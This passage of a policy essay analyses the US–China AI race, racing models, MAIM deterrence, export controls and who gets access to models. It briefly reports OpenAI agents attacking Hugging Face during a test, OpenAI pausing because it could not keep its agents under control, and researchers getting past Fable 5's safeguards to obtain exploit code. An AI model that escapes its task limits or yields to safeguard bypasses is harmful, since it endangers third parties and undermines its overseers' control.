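Now let μ be 0.5, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team twice as much as the largest possible difference in capability. The formulas then give these results for two teams:

| Enmity | Risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities | Risk if both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
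| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

The technology is the same in every row, and only the teams' attitudes to each other differ. A leader who persuades people that a rival's success would be intolerable may therefore make a disaster more likely, even if nobody's AI becomes more dangerous in itself. A defender of the entente can answer that some enmity is justified, because people are right to strongly oppose a rival's victory if it would lead to permanent dictatorship. In the model, though, fear of a rival's victory raises the risk of disaster whether it is justified or exaggerated.

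Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams at full enmity and no information, the risk in this example rises from 75 to 90 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues were more surprised to find that information about capabilities also increases the risk. Teams without this information are always safest, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

The case in which all teams know each other's capabilities also partly supports the entente. Suppose one team leads by d and takes precautions s. The follower can win only by cutting its own precautions to s − d, which gives it a payoff of s − d. If it doesn't try, the leader wins and the follower gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = d/e, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the follower a reason to overtake it.

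A larger lead therefore increases safety, but by less when enmity is higher. A lead of 0.25 allows full precautions if enmity is 0.25, but only a quarter of full precautions if enmity is 1. If a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, the leader can take no more precautions than before. Chip controls and talk of authoritarian enemies could together have this effect.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that real teams may have different levels of enmity and only rough knowledge of each other's capabilities, and that a real race would develop over time. The model's teams also can't negotiate, steal each other's work, attack each other or share safety research. A safe AI counts as a success whatever its owner does with it, so the danger of a dictator controlling AI enters the model only as part of the other team's enmity. The model can show which changes raise or lower the risk, but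 its percentages are not forecasts.

### A race that nobody wins

Soon after Amodei proposed the entente, Tegmark called it a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars*. He thought both sides would lose if either built AGI, because developers were much closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He expected that if the West scaled up quickly, China would do the same and both would neglect safety.

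He was sceptical of the work companies had done so far. He argued that most of it trained language models not to say harmful things, which is different from making sure that an AI system does not have harmful goals. In terms of the racing model, he was claiming that s would stay close to zero in the time available, so it would hardly matter who won.

The best short reply to Tegmark's essay came from an early commenter, who argued that people who accept the danger of losing control of AI may fear permanent authoritarian rule even more. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that Amodei would put lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably accept some risk of losing control. But racing changes both probabilities, and the commenter's figures do not show by how much.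 A race that raised the chance of losing control from 10 to 40 per cent would have to greatly reduce the chance of lasting authoritarianism to be worthwhile.

Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Each country would approve such tools under its own safety standards, as it does with medicines and aircraft. AGI would need a numerical safety guarantee before anyone could deploy it, and the riskiest development would need approval too. He pointed out that regulators already require jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then press other countries to follow.

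This works if both governments believe that nobody can control AGI, but a government that thinks it can control AGI would have a reason to cheat. It is also hard to say which systems count as tools. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been given a specific task in a test, so they might have passed for tools the day before the attack.

### What a decisive lead might provoke

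Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions made by advocates of a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that these assumptions are also reasons not to race.

To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to overcome that country's ability to retaliate. A rival that expected to lose this ability would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. It could also try to steal the technology. If the theft succeeded, the leader would lose much of its advantage, and if it failed, the rival would be more tempted to attack.

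The same assumptions make it harder to keep control of the AI. Other countries could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop and test safety methods. A democracy that won the race might also stop being one, because the few people controlling the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

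Defenders of the entente can reply by proposing a more modest goal, a technological lead across the economy and the armed forces. This might deter China without making its leaders think they are about to lose everything. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish such a lead from a race to superintelligence. But it is also less urgent to achieve, and it falls short of the lasting military superiority that Amodei proposed.

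Another reply is that rivals wouldn't attack. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they give several reasons to think an attack is unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They think the risk of attack would be much higher if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

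*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability. Schmidt had chaired the American commission that wanted a two-generation lead in chips, but he and his co-authors opposed an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. They expected China to sabotage such a project rather than wait for the United States to dictate terms to it. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

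A state could spy on a rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a state could not easily protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre. They hoped fear of sabotage would discourage any bid for dominance and lead governments to accept inspections. They still wanted countries to compete by making their own chips and using AI in their armed forces.

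A supporter of the entente could object that this kind of deterrence depends on seeing the danger in time. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look like the one before it, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. The entente also includes better security, which would make sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues consider heavy fortification itself dangerous, because a rival could take it as a sign that the owner is preparing to seize a decisive lead.

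In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see deterrence as promising but think it would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. They warn that if projects became resistant to hacking, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. The Iranian strikes in the UAE showed that data centres are vulnerable. But Iran was already at war, and nobody has yet bombed a nuclear-armed state's data centre to stop that state from training a model.

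### Is China trying to get there first?

China's government said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. A country can pursue that goal through better factories, hospitals and weapons without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to win a race to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race.

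Rendall and colleagues draw on the work of the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. His *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside information and stand to gain from policies that favour competition. Arms manufacturers and armed forces have exaggerated foreign threats under similar conditions.

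If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the framing could create the race it describes, as *Against Aschenbrenner* warned. This corresponds to raising enmity in the racing model.

The entente's defenders have two good answers. First, China's government may hide its most important projects, so its public behaviour is limited evidence. Second, China could be a serious competitor without racing for superintelligence, because its companies could get close to it by improving commercial models and copying what works elsewhere. The government's intentions still matter, though, because a country that mainly wants economic growth has less to lose from an agreement limiting the most dangerous systems.

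The United States hasn't always behaved as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, including by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world probably wouldn't sell its rival the hardware for a share of the revenue.

### How far ahead is the United States?

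Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. In its figures, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Democracies that slow down can gain only as much extra time as their original lead. An average lead would give them seven months, less than the year or two that Amodei, a supporter of the entente, hoped for.

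Estimates of the gap also depend on how researchers measure it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose a new Chinese model scores 150, and American models scored 148 nine months ago and 152 five months ago. The gap is nine months when measured from the weaker American model and five from the stronger one. Drawing a smooth line between the two American scores gives seven months, and scaling01 prefers this method.

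Epoch AI's figures for 2026 present a similar puzzle. Epoch reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. But it also reports that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Uneven progress could explain the difference, since a few large jumps in a short period would let the leading score gain 8 points in less time.

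Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and when the best one is, China's best model must be at least that good. The open-weight figure therefore suggests that a Chinese developer can get close to the frontier, although it does not directly estimate the gap between the United States and China.

According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and described it as largely closed. Converting that percentage into a lead in months requires knowing how quickly scores on the test are rising. The Index also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, while China produced more of the most important research papers.

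These comparisons all leave out models that companies have built but not released. They also provide little information about how many copies of a model each country can run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the quality of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how much they can use them.

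### Have chip controls widened the gap?

There is no good evidence that export controls have kept democracies ahead. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, a few months after the first major controls, so it can't show what the gap would have been without them. The average gap of seven months is compatible with the controls having had little effect, or having kept China from closing the gap.

The figures come from a period when the controls were partial and changing. Nvidia designed chips to get around them, Trump relaxed them, and Chinese companies could use American chips abroad. Stricter controls might have had more effect.

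Chinese developers can also narrow the gap without more chips by reading published research, studying open-weight models and distilling stronger ones. Good test results from a Chinese model therefore don't prove that the chip controls failed, since its developer may have relied on these other methods.

The controls probably have a larger effect on the number of AI systems China can run. A company without enough chips to both train a new model and serve its customers will have to slow one or the other, even if its best model scores almost as well as an American one. This could help the United States put more AI systems to work on safety research, but the country could just as easily use them to write advertisements or design weapons.

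Controls may also make China more hostile and, as Huang argued, encourage it to develop its own chips. The controls make AI safer only if the lead they add outweighs the hostility they cause, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to know.

### Have American companies spent their lead on safety?

American laboratories slowed down in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it announced a wider pause after another incident. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a significant delay because six weeks is about a fifth of the average lead over China.

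OpenAI paused because it was struggling to keep its own agents under control. That would be a good reason to stop even if China were level or ahead. To show that a company slowed down because it had a lead, you would need to know that it would have continued with a smaller one. Amodei's case for a large lead is some evidence of how he would use one, but Anthropic's delay came while he was calling for a slower pace across the industry for other reasons too.

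In the racing model, a team's precautions depend on its lead over the next team, whatever that team's nationality. OpenAI's closest competitors include Anthropic and Google, so a seven-month lead over China doesn't mean that OpenAI can lose seven months without falling behind. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its American rivals, even if China is kept further back.

That is a strong argument for the part of Amodei's 2026 plan in which companies in democratic countries agree on limits together. The support he received from rival companies suggests that some would welcome a shared limit they wouldn't accept alone. If they carried out this part of the plan, it would be the clearest case so far of using a lead in AI for safety.

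The American government has mostly treated the lead as something to protect. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Rendall and colleagues cite his administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn about losing ground to competitors. Lehane had made the same argument for OpenAI in 2025. Both use the lead as a reason to avoid safety rules, although Aschenbrenner had said it would leave time for safety work. The voluntary testing and audits that Trump introduced in 2026 are a small step toward such rules, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

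### Would rivals keep an agreement?

People who support a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which each state would prefer to hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will race. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

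With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it is quite distrustful of its rival. If p is the chance that the rival also holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, about 11 per cent.

A supporter of the entente would dispute the numbers. If being left behind means permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship, it might deserve a payoff of −20 instead of 0. The state would then need to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. And if winning alone is worth more than 10, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about cooperation is therefore about how good winning would be, which depends on Tegmark's question of whether anyone could control what they had built.

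Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows why governments might still race. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. But even an imperfect agreement would reverse the decision if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

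Checking compliance is the harder part. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Katzke and Futerman were more optimistic, arguing that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Their argument looks less convincing now that companies develop their most advanced models as commercial products. One possible solution, which Hendrycks and colleagues call speculative, is to have an AI system inspect a data centre's code and report only whether its owner is following the rules, though both governments would have to trust that system.

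Even a successful agreement might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make its development much harder to police. They therefore put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if talks on limiting AI fail. Such research would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

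Joint research also requires less trust than a moratorium, because a country can share a safety method without slowing its own work. The United States would benefit from safer Chinese AI, since a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too. Some safety methods also make AI more useful, so the two governments would still have to decide which ones to share.

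## What reaches people outside the coalition?

More than a fifth of the world's people live in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits eight United Nations members (earlier counts gave seven): Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits the same eight and thirteen more, among them Afghanistan, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen. About half a billion people live in those thirteen countries.

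Both companies serve Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan, so neither chooses countries by whether they hold elections. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" but doesn't explain them for each country, and OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places. Many of the thirteen are at war or under sanctions or arms embargoes, so the cost and legal risk of doing business there probably explain more of their exclusion than their politics do.

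### Governments, residents and owners

Banning a government and banning the country's residents need different justifications. An army could use a frontier model to plan cyberattacks, and secret police could use one to search intercepted messages. Those are reasons to ban the government, but they do not apply to a student in Tehran who wants help with chemistry.

The case for excluding her too is that a company can't easily tell who is behind an account. A government could use accounts in its citizens' names, or a rival developer could open thousands of them to distil the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its existing ban on access from China had not stopped them, though it may have made the copying slower and more expensive.

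American law sometimes treats a country's people differently from its government. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, the US Treasury widened a licence that lets companies offer Iranians many communication services while sanctions on their government continue. Such an exception would achieve less in China, because the government itself blocks ChatGPT.

In September 2025, Anthropic added a ban on serving any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve, regardless of where the company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel Chinese-owned companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. Anthropic also feared these companies would build tools for the Chinese military,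 distil its models, and "compete globally with trusted technology companies".

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms had commercial as well as strategic motives, but it also cost the company business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, and that no major American AI company had publicly adopted such a rule before. The ban is based on a company's ownership, so a French employee of a Chinese-owned company cannot use Claude at work, although a Chinese student in Paris still can.

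### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

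Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Mythos remained limited to approved partners.

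The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a test in which eight other models all produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

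Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Officials may also have worried less about this technique than about a later one that would reach Mythos's stronger abilities. Some reports mentioned a fear that a China-linked group would exploit the weakness, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government.

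The legal method was new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence and treated giving someone access to a model as an export. It did this in a letter to one company. DW reported that officials asked OpenAI the same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

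The order made no exception for democracies, so a hospital in Canada lost Fable along with everyone else. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI against letting the United States "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. He thought this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

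| What the restriction depends on | Example | Someone it excludes who is an unlikely threat |
|---|---|---|
| Where you are | OpenAI's and Anthropic's country lists | A student in Tehran |
| Who owns your employer | Anthropic's 2025 rule | A French employee of a Chinese-owned firm |
| Your nationality | The Fable order | A Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco |

### Where the computers are

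AI data centres are much more concentrated than AI users. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford checked where nine large cloud companies had sites renting out AI chips at the end of 2024. They found sites in just over thirty countries, with very few in Africa or South America. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the sites.

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, instead added up the computing power of the large machines they could identify. The United States had about 75 per cent of it and China 15. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners may disclose less, so the exact shares are uncertain. Both studies predate most of the construction in the Gulf and India.

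American policy explains some of this. About forty countries already needed licences for advanced chips before November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule added five more, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the same rule sets a threshold, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for renting computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

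That many H100s would cost more than $22 million at the often quoted price of roughly $30,000 each. The limit matters a great deal to Alibaba but little to a company in the Central African Republic, which is also on the embargo list, because hardly any company there could afford to reach it. Kenya and Nigeria do not need these licences. They have few AI data centres mainly because the buildings are expensive and need a large, steady supply of electricity.

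People in Kenya can use ChatGPT even when it runs on servers in another country. A local data centre matters more for who controls the service and who collects the taxes than for whether people can use it.

### Who uses AI?

The most detailed recent figures on use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts with anonymised usage data from its own software, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The table combines the figures in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the second-quarter figures in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

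| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between use in the North and use in the South has hardly changed. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew by about 5.2 per cent of its starting level in the South and 4.7 per cent in the North.

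These numbers are rough. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out that one visit to any of 19 AI tools counts as use, so an engineer who works with AI all day is counted the same as someone who tried it once. Critics also doubt the estimates for countries where few people use Microsoft's products. Chinese official statistics put use in China well above Microsoft's 16.4 per cent. The categories "North" and "South" are also not income groups.

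Other data do show a link with income. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person tended to use Claude about 0.7 per cent more per working-age person. OpenAI reported the same month that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both can be true, because a country where use grows rapidly from a very low level can remain far behind for years.

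### Policy, money or language?

Internet access is probably the largest single cause of the gap in use. Microsoft estimates that 90.1 per cent of people in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South have it. Dividing AI use by internet access gives the share of internet users who use AI, which is about 30.5 per cent in the North and 23.4 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and 23.4 per cent of its internet users still used AI, AI use there would rise from 15.4 per cent of people to 21.1 per cent. That would close 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap, or nearly half.

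The calculation mixes figures for working-age people and for whole populations, and newly connected people might use AI less because they are poorer. Access to electricity also matters. In the South, 11 per cent of people have none, and many others have an unreliable supply. The gap in basic digital skills is about as large as the gap in internet access.

Language matters too. In Japan, AI use rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft credits partly to models getting better at Japanese. It found that the gap between English and Japanese scores on a common knowledge test fell from 20 percentage points to 9 between two generations of OpenAI's models. But companies had a good reason to improve their Japanese because Japan is a rich market, and they have less to gain from serving speakers of many African languages. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global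 AI adoption accelerates* (2026) describes a project by Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub to build the data and models these languages lack.

The country bans seem to have a smaller effect on how many people use AI. Thailand has full access to American services, but Microsoft estimated its rate of AI use at 12.4 per cent in early 2026, below China's, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Iran, Belarus and Russia, all absent from OpenAI's list, were among the fifteen economies where use had grown fastest since mid-2025. People there get around the bans or use other AI services. The bans affect which AI they use, how good it is and what happens to their data.

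### Do Chinese models fill the gap?

DeepSeek reaches people outside the coalition to some extent. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that it had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba, 43 per cent in Russia and roughly a quarter in Iran, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters in places where a $20 monthly subscription is a large share of someone's income or where foreign card payments don't work.

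These figures are less reliable for countries where Microsoft has little data. They also cover all use of DeepSeek, and most individuals probably use its app, which sends their questions to servers in China. Running an open-weight model locally avoids that, but the most capable ones need expensive chips, so a university or company in Ethiopia might run one and offer it to others.

National Law Review gives larger numbers. Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, and Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads. Neither figure counts people, and one developer can download a model many times. OpenRouter's customers can usually buy American models too, and choose Chinese ones for their price. So there is good evidence that Chinese models are popular, and some evidence that they reach people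 whom American companies exclude.

This weakens the security case for banning a country's residents. If an Iranian engineer can use a model that is less than a year behind the best American one, keeping her off ChatGPT denies her government little. It also gives her a reason to learn Chinese tools. The ban makes more sense for the few models with dangerous abilities that nobody has published.

### A share without a say

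In Amodei's plan, countries that meet the coalition's conditions receive access and benefits. Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, objected that Amodei's June 2026 essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of something a coalition might choose to distribute. Yet many of them would suffer most from an engineered disease or a cyberattack, because their hospitals have few spare beds and their power and payment systems are poorly defended. Ryan proposed UN talks on verification, a central role for the most exposed countries in setting standards, inspections that can work between rivals, and a widely accepted body to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

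Ryan is a little unfair to Amodei, who hoped the whole world would eventually join. But a country that joins later accepts rules that others wrote. Ryan also raised a harder problem for his own argument. In 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. He concluded that governments should start designing inspections early, but the example also suggests that a powerful country can refuse them.

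A defender of the coalition could reply that people do not need a say in decisions about AI to benefit from it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the company published these predictions for free, they helped researchers in poor countries who had no say in how AlphaFold was built. Medicines can spread in the same way.

The history of HIV treatment supports this reply only in part, because the medicine spread several years late and with the help of bargaining by the countries that needed it. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. Most African patients went without until 2001, when the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year. That November, developing countries used their influence at the World Trade Organization to win a declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting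 public health.

### What other governments want

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley, the first to be held in a developing country. About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration mentions a voluntary "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", which is about giving more countries access to computing power, data and models. "Democratic" here describes how widely AI is shared, whatever the political system of the country that made it.

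The American delegation accepted the declaration but not a global authority. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A week earlier, the UN General Assembly had voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, to appoint a scientific panel on AI with forty members from around the world. The panel gives developing countries the kind of seat Ryan wanted, but it can only assess evidence, not inspect or restrict anything.

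Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, all democracies, joined China and Russia in a July 2025 BRICS statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent because they wanted to build their own capacity as well as use other people's.

Few of these governments want to choose a side permanently. India signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration during its own summit, and Malaysia, which the United States suspects of letting chips reach China, plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports. After the Fable order, *AI in the grip of state control?*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint, argued that Washington had moved from controlling chips to controlling who may use the AI that runs on them. Although India had joined Pax Silica by then, its citizens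 had lost access to Fable like everyone else's.

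## Can the framing be squared with pledges to all humanity?

An Indian engineer who lost access to Fable in June 2026 might reasonably have asked whether she still belonged to the humanity that AI was supposed to benefit. There are four plausible replies:

- Everyone should still benefit, and leadership by democracies is the safest way to make that happen.
- The early pledges said who should benefit. The newer language only adds who should build AI and decide how people use it.
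- Developers and governments once promised the benefits to everyone, and now offer them as a reward for siding with the United States and its allies.
- A duty to humanity includes people under authoritarian governments, so anyone who shuts them out and never listens to them is breaking it.

### Leadership as a means

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most developed argument that everyone would benefit if democracies led in AI. It argues that if authoritarian governments set the rules for AI, the technology is less likely to turn out well "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else".

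Its best example is Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Those repairs also protect people who use Firefox in China.

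But a lead can help people on average while leaving some worse off. Suppose AI is worth 50 to someone outside the coalition if democracies lead and share it, and 20 if an authoritarian state leads. Suppose also that export controls and other efforts raise the democracies' chance of leading from 60 to 80 per cent. Her expected benefit rises by 0.2 × (50 − 20), or 6. If the democracies share so little that AI is worth only 25 to her, her expected benefit rises by only 1.

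These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends as much on sharing as on leading. Her gain also has to be weighed against her losses, since she may have to use worse models for years and the rivalry may make a disaster more likely. A pledge to benefit "all" has to benefit her as well as the average person.

Some supporters of an AI lead may not be seeking it to benefit everyone. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Someone who would be satisfied with hegemony can't defend the strategy as a way to benefit everyone, but Amodei can because he has said what he wants the lead for.

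### A clarification of who builds and decides

OpenAI could promise that AI will benefit everyone and later conclude, without breaking that promise, that democracies should build it. Similarly, a charity that promises to vaccinate every child can still choose which nurses to employ.

OpenAI's official mission supports this reading, because the group it promises to benefit did not shrink. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in the company's tax filings. In the filing for 2024, the year of Altman's op-ed on democracies, OpenAI replaced "humanity" with "all of humanity" and deleted nearly everything else, including the references to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies accountability in non-profits, told Fortune that without any mention of safety it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for it. The remaining promise is also hard to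 enforce, because the boards have no stated test for whether everyone has benefited.

The comparison with the charity works when the question is who builds AI, but less well when it is who controls it. Nurses don't choose which children to vaccinate, whereas the people who control AI can decide what counts as a benefit and who receives it.

The framing also doesn't fit the Bletchley Declaration. China signed it, and would hardly have done so if the text had added to "for the good of all" that democracies must lead. A government can adopt that view later, but it can't claim that the signatories agreed to it.

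### From a promise to a reward

Amodei's 2024 plan, Lehane's tiers and the Trump administration's AI alliance all made access to AI or its benefits depend on what a country's government did. OpenAI originally wanted the benefits spread as evenly as possible, but these conditions leave some people out by design.

A defender could answer that the pledges never specified who would get what, so the democratic framing can't narrow them. The conditions may also help the people they affect. If a government gives up AI-powered surveillance to join Amodei's coalition, its citizens gain freedom as well as technology.

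This is a good defence of setting conditions for governments, but a patient can't make her government meet them. So far, though, developers and the US government have mostly restricted access to chips and the strongest models, while free chatbots remain available in many autocracies.

### People who were never asked

Anthropic writes in *2028* that it does not seek to undermine "the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people" and that its concern is with the party that rules them. But in the future it hopes for, Chinese AI companies sell to little more than a small group of autocracies. That would weaken the party and also put engineers in Shenzhen out of work, because it is hard to write an export rule that hurts a government without hurting its people.

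In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told a US Senate committee that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Anthropic describes its mission as making sure that humanity gets through the transition to powerful AI safely. The two priorities are often compatible, since a stolen model could harm people in any country, but when they conflict, a company has to choose which to put first.

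The best defence is that keeping AI from the Chinese Communist Party protects Chinese people, who Amodei has written are most likely to suffer from its AI-enabled repression. A guardian may sometimes act for people without asking them, but must act in their interests and should find out what those are where possible. None of the plans for a democratic lead includes a way to learn what Chinese people's interests are. The charge of contradiction therefore succeeds against people who claim to act for humanity but make no attempt to hear from those they exclude, though it doesn't succeed against every kind of exclusion.

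### Who is entitled to a say?

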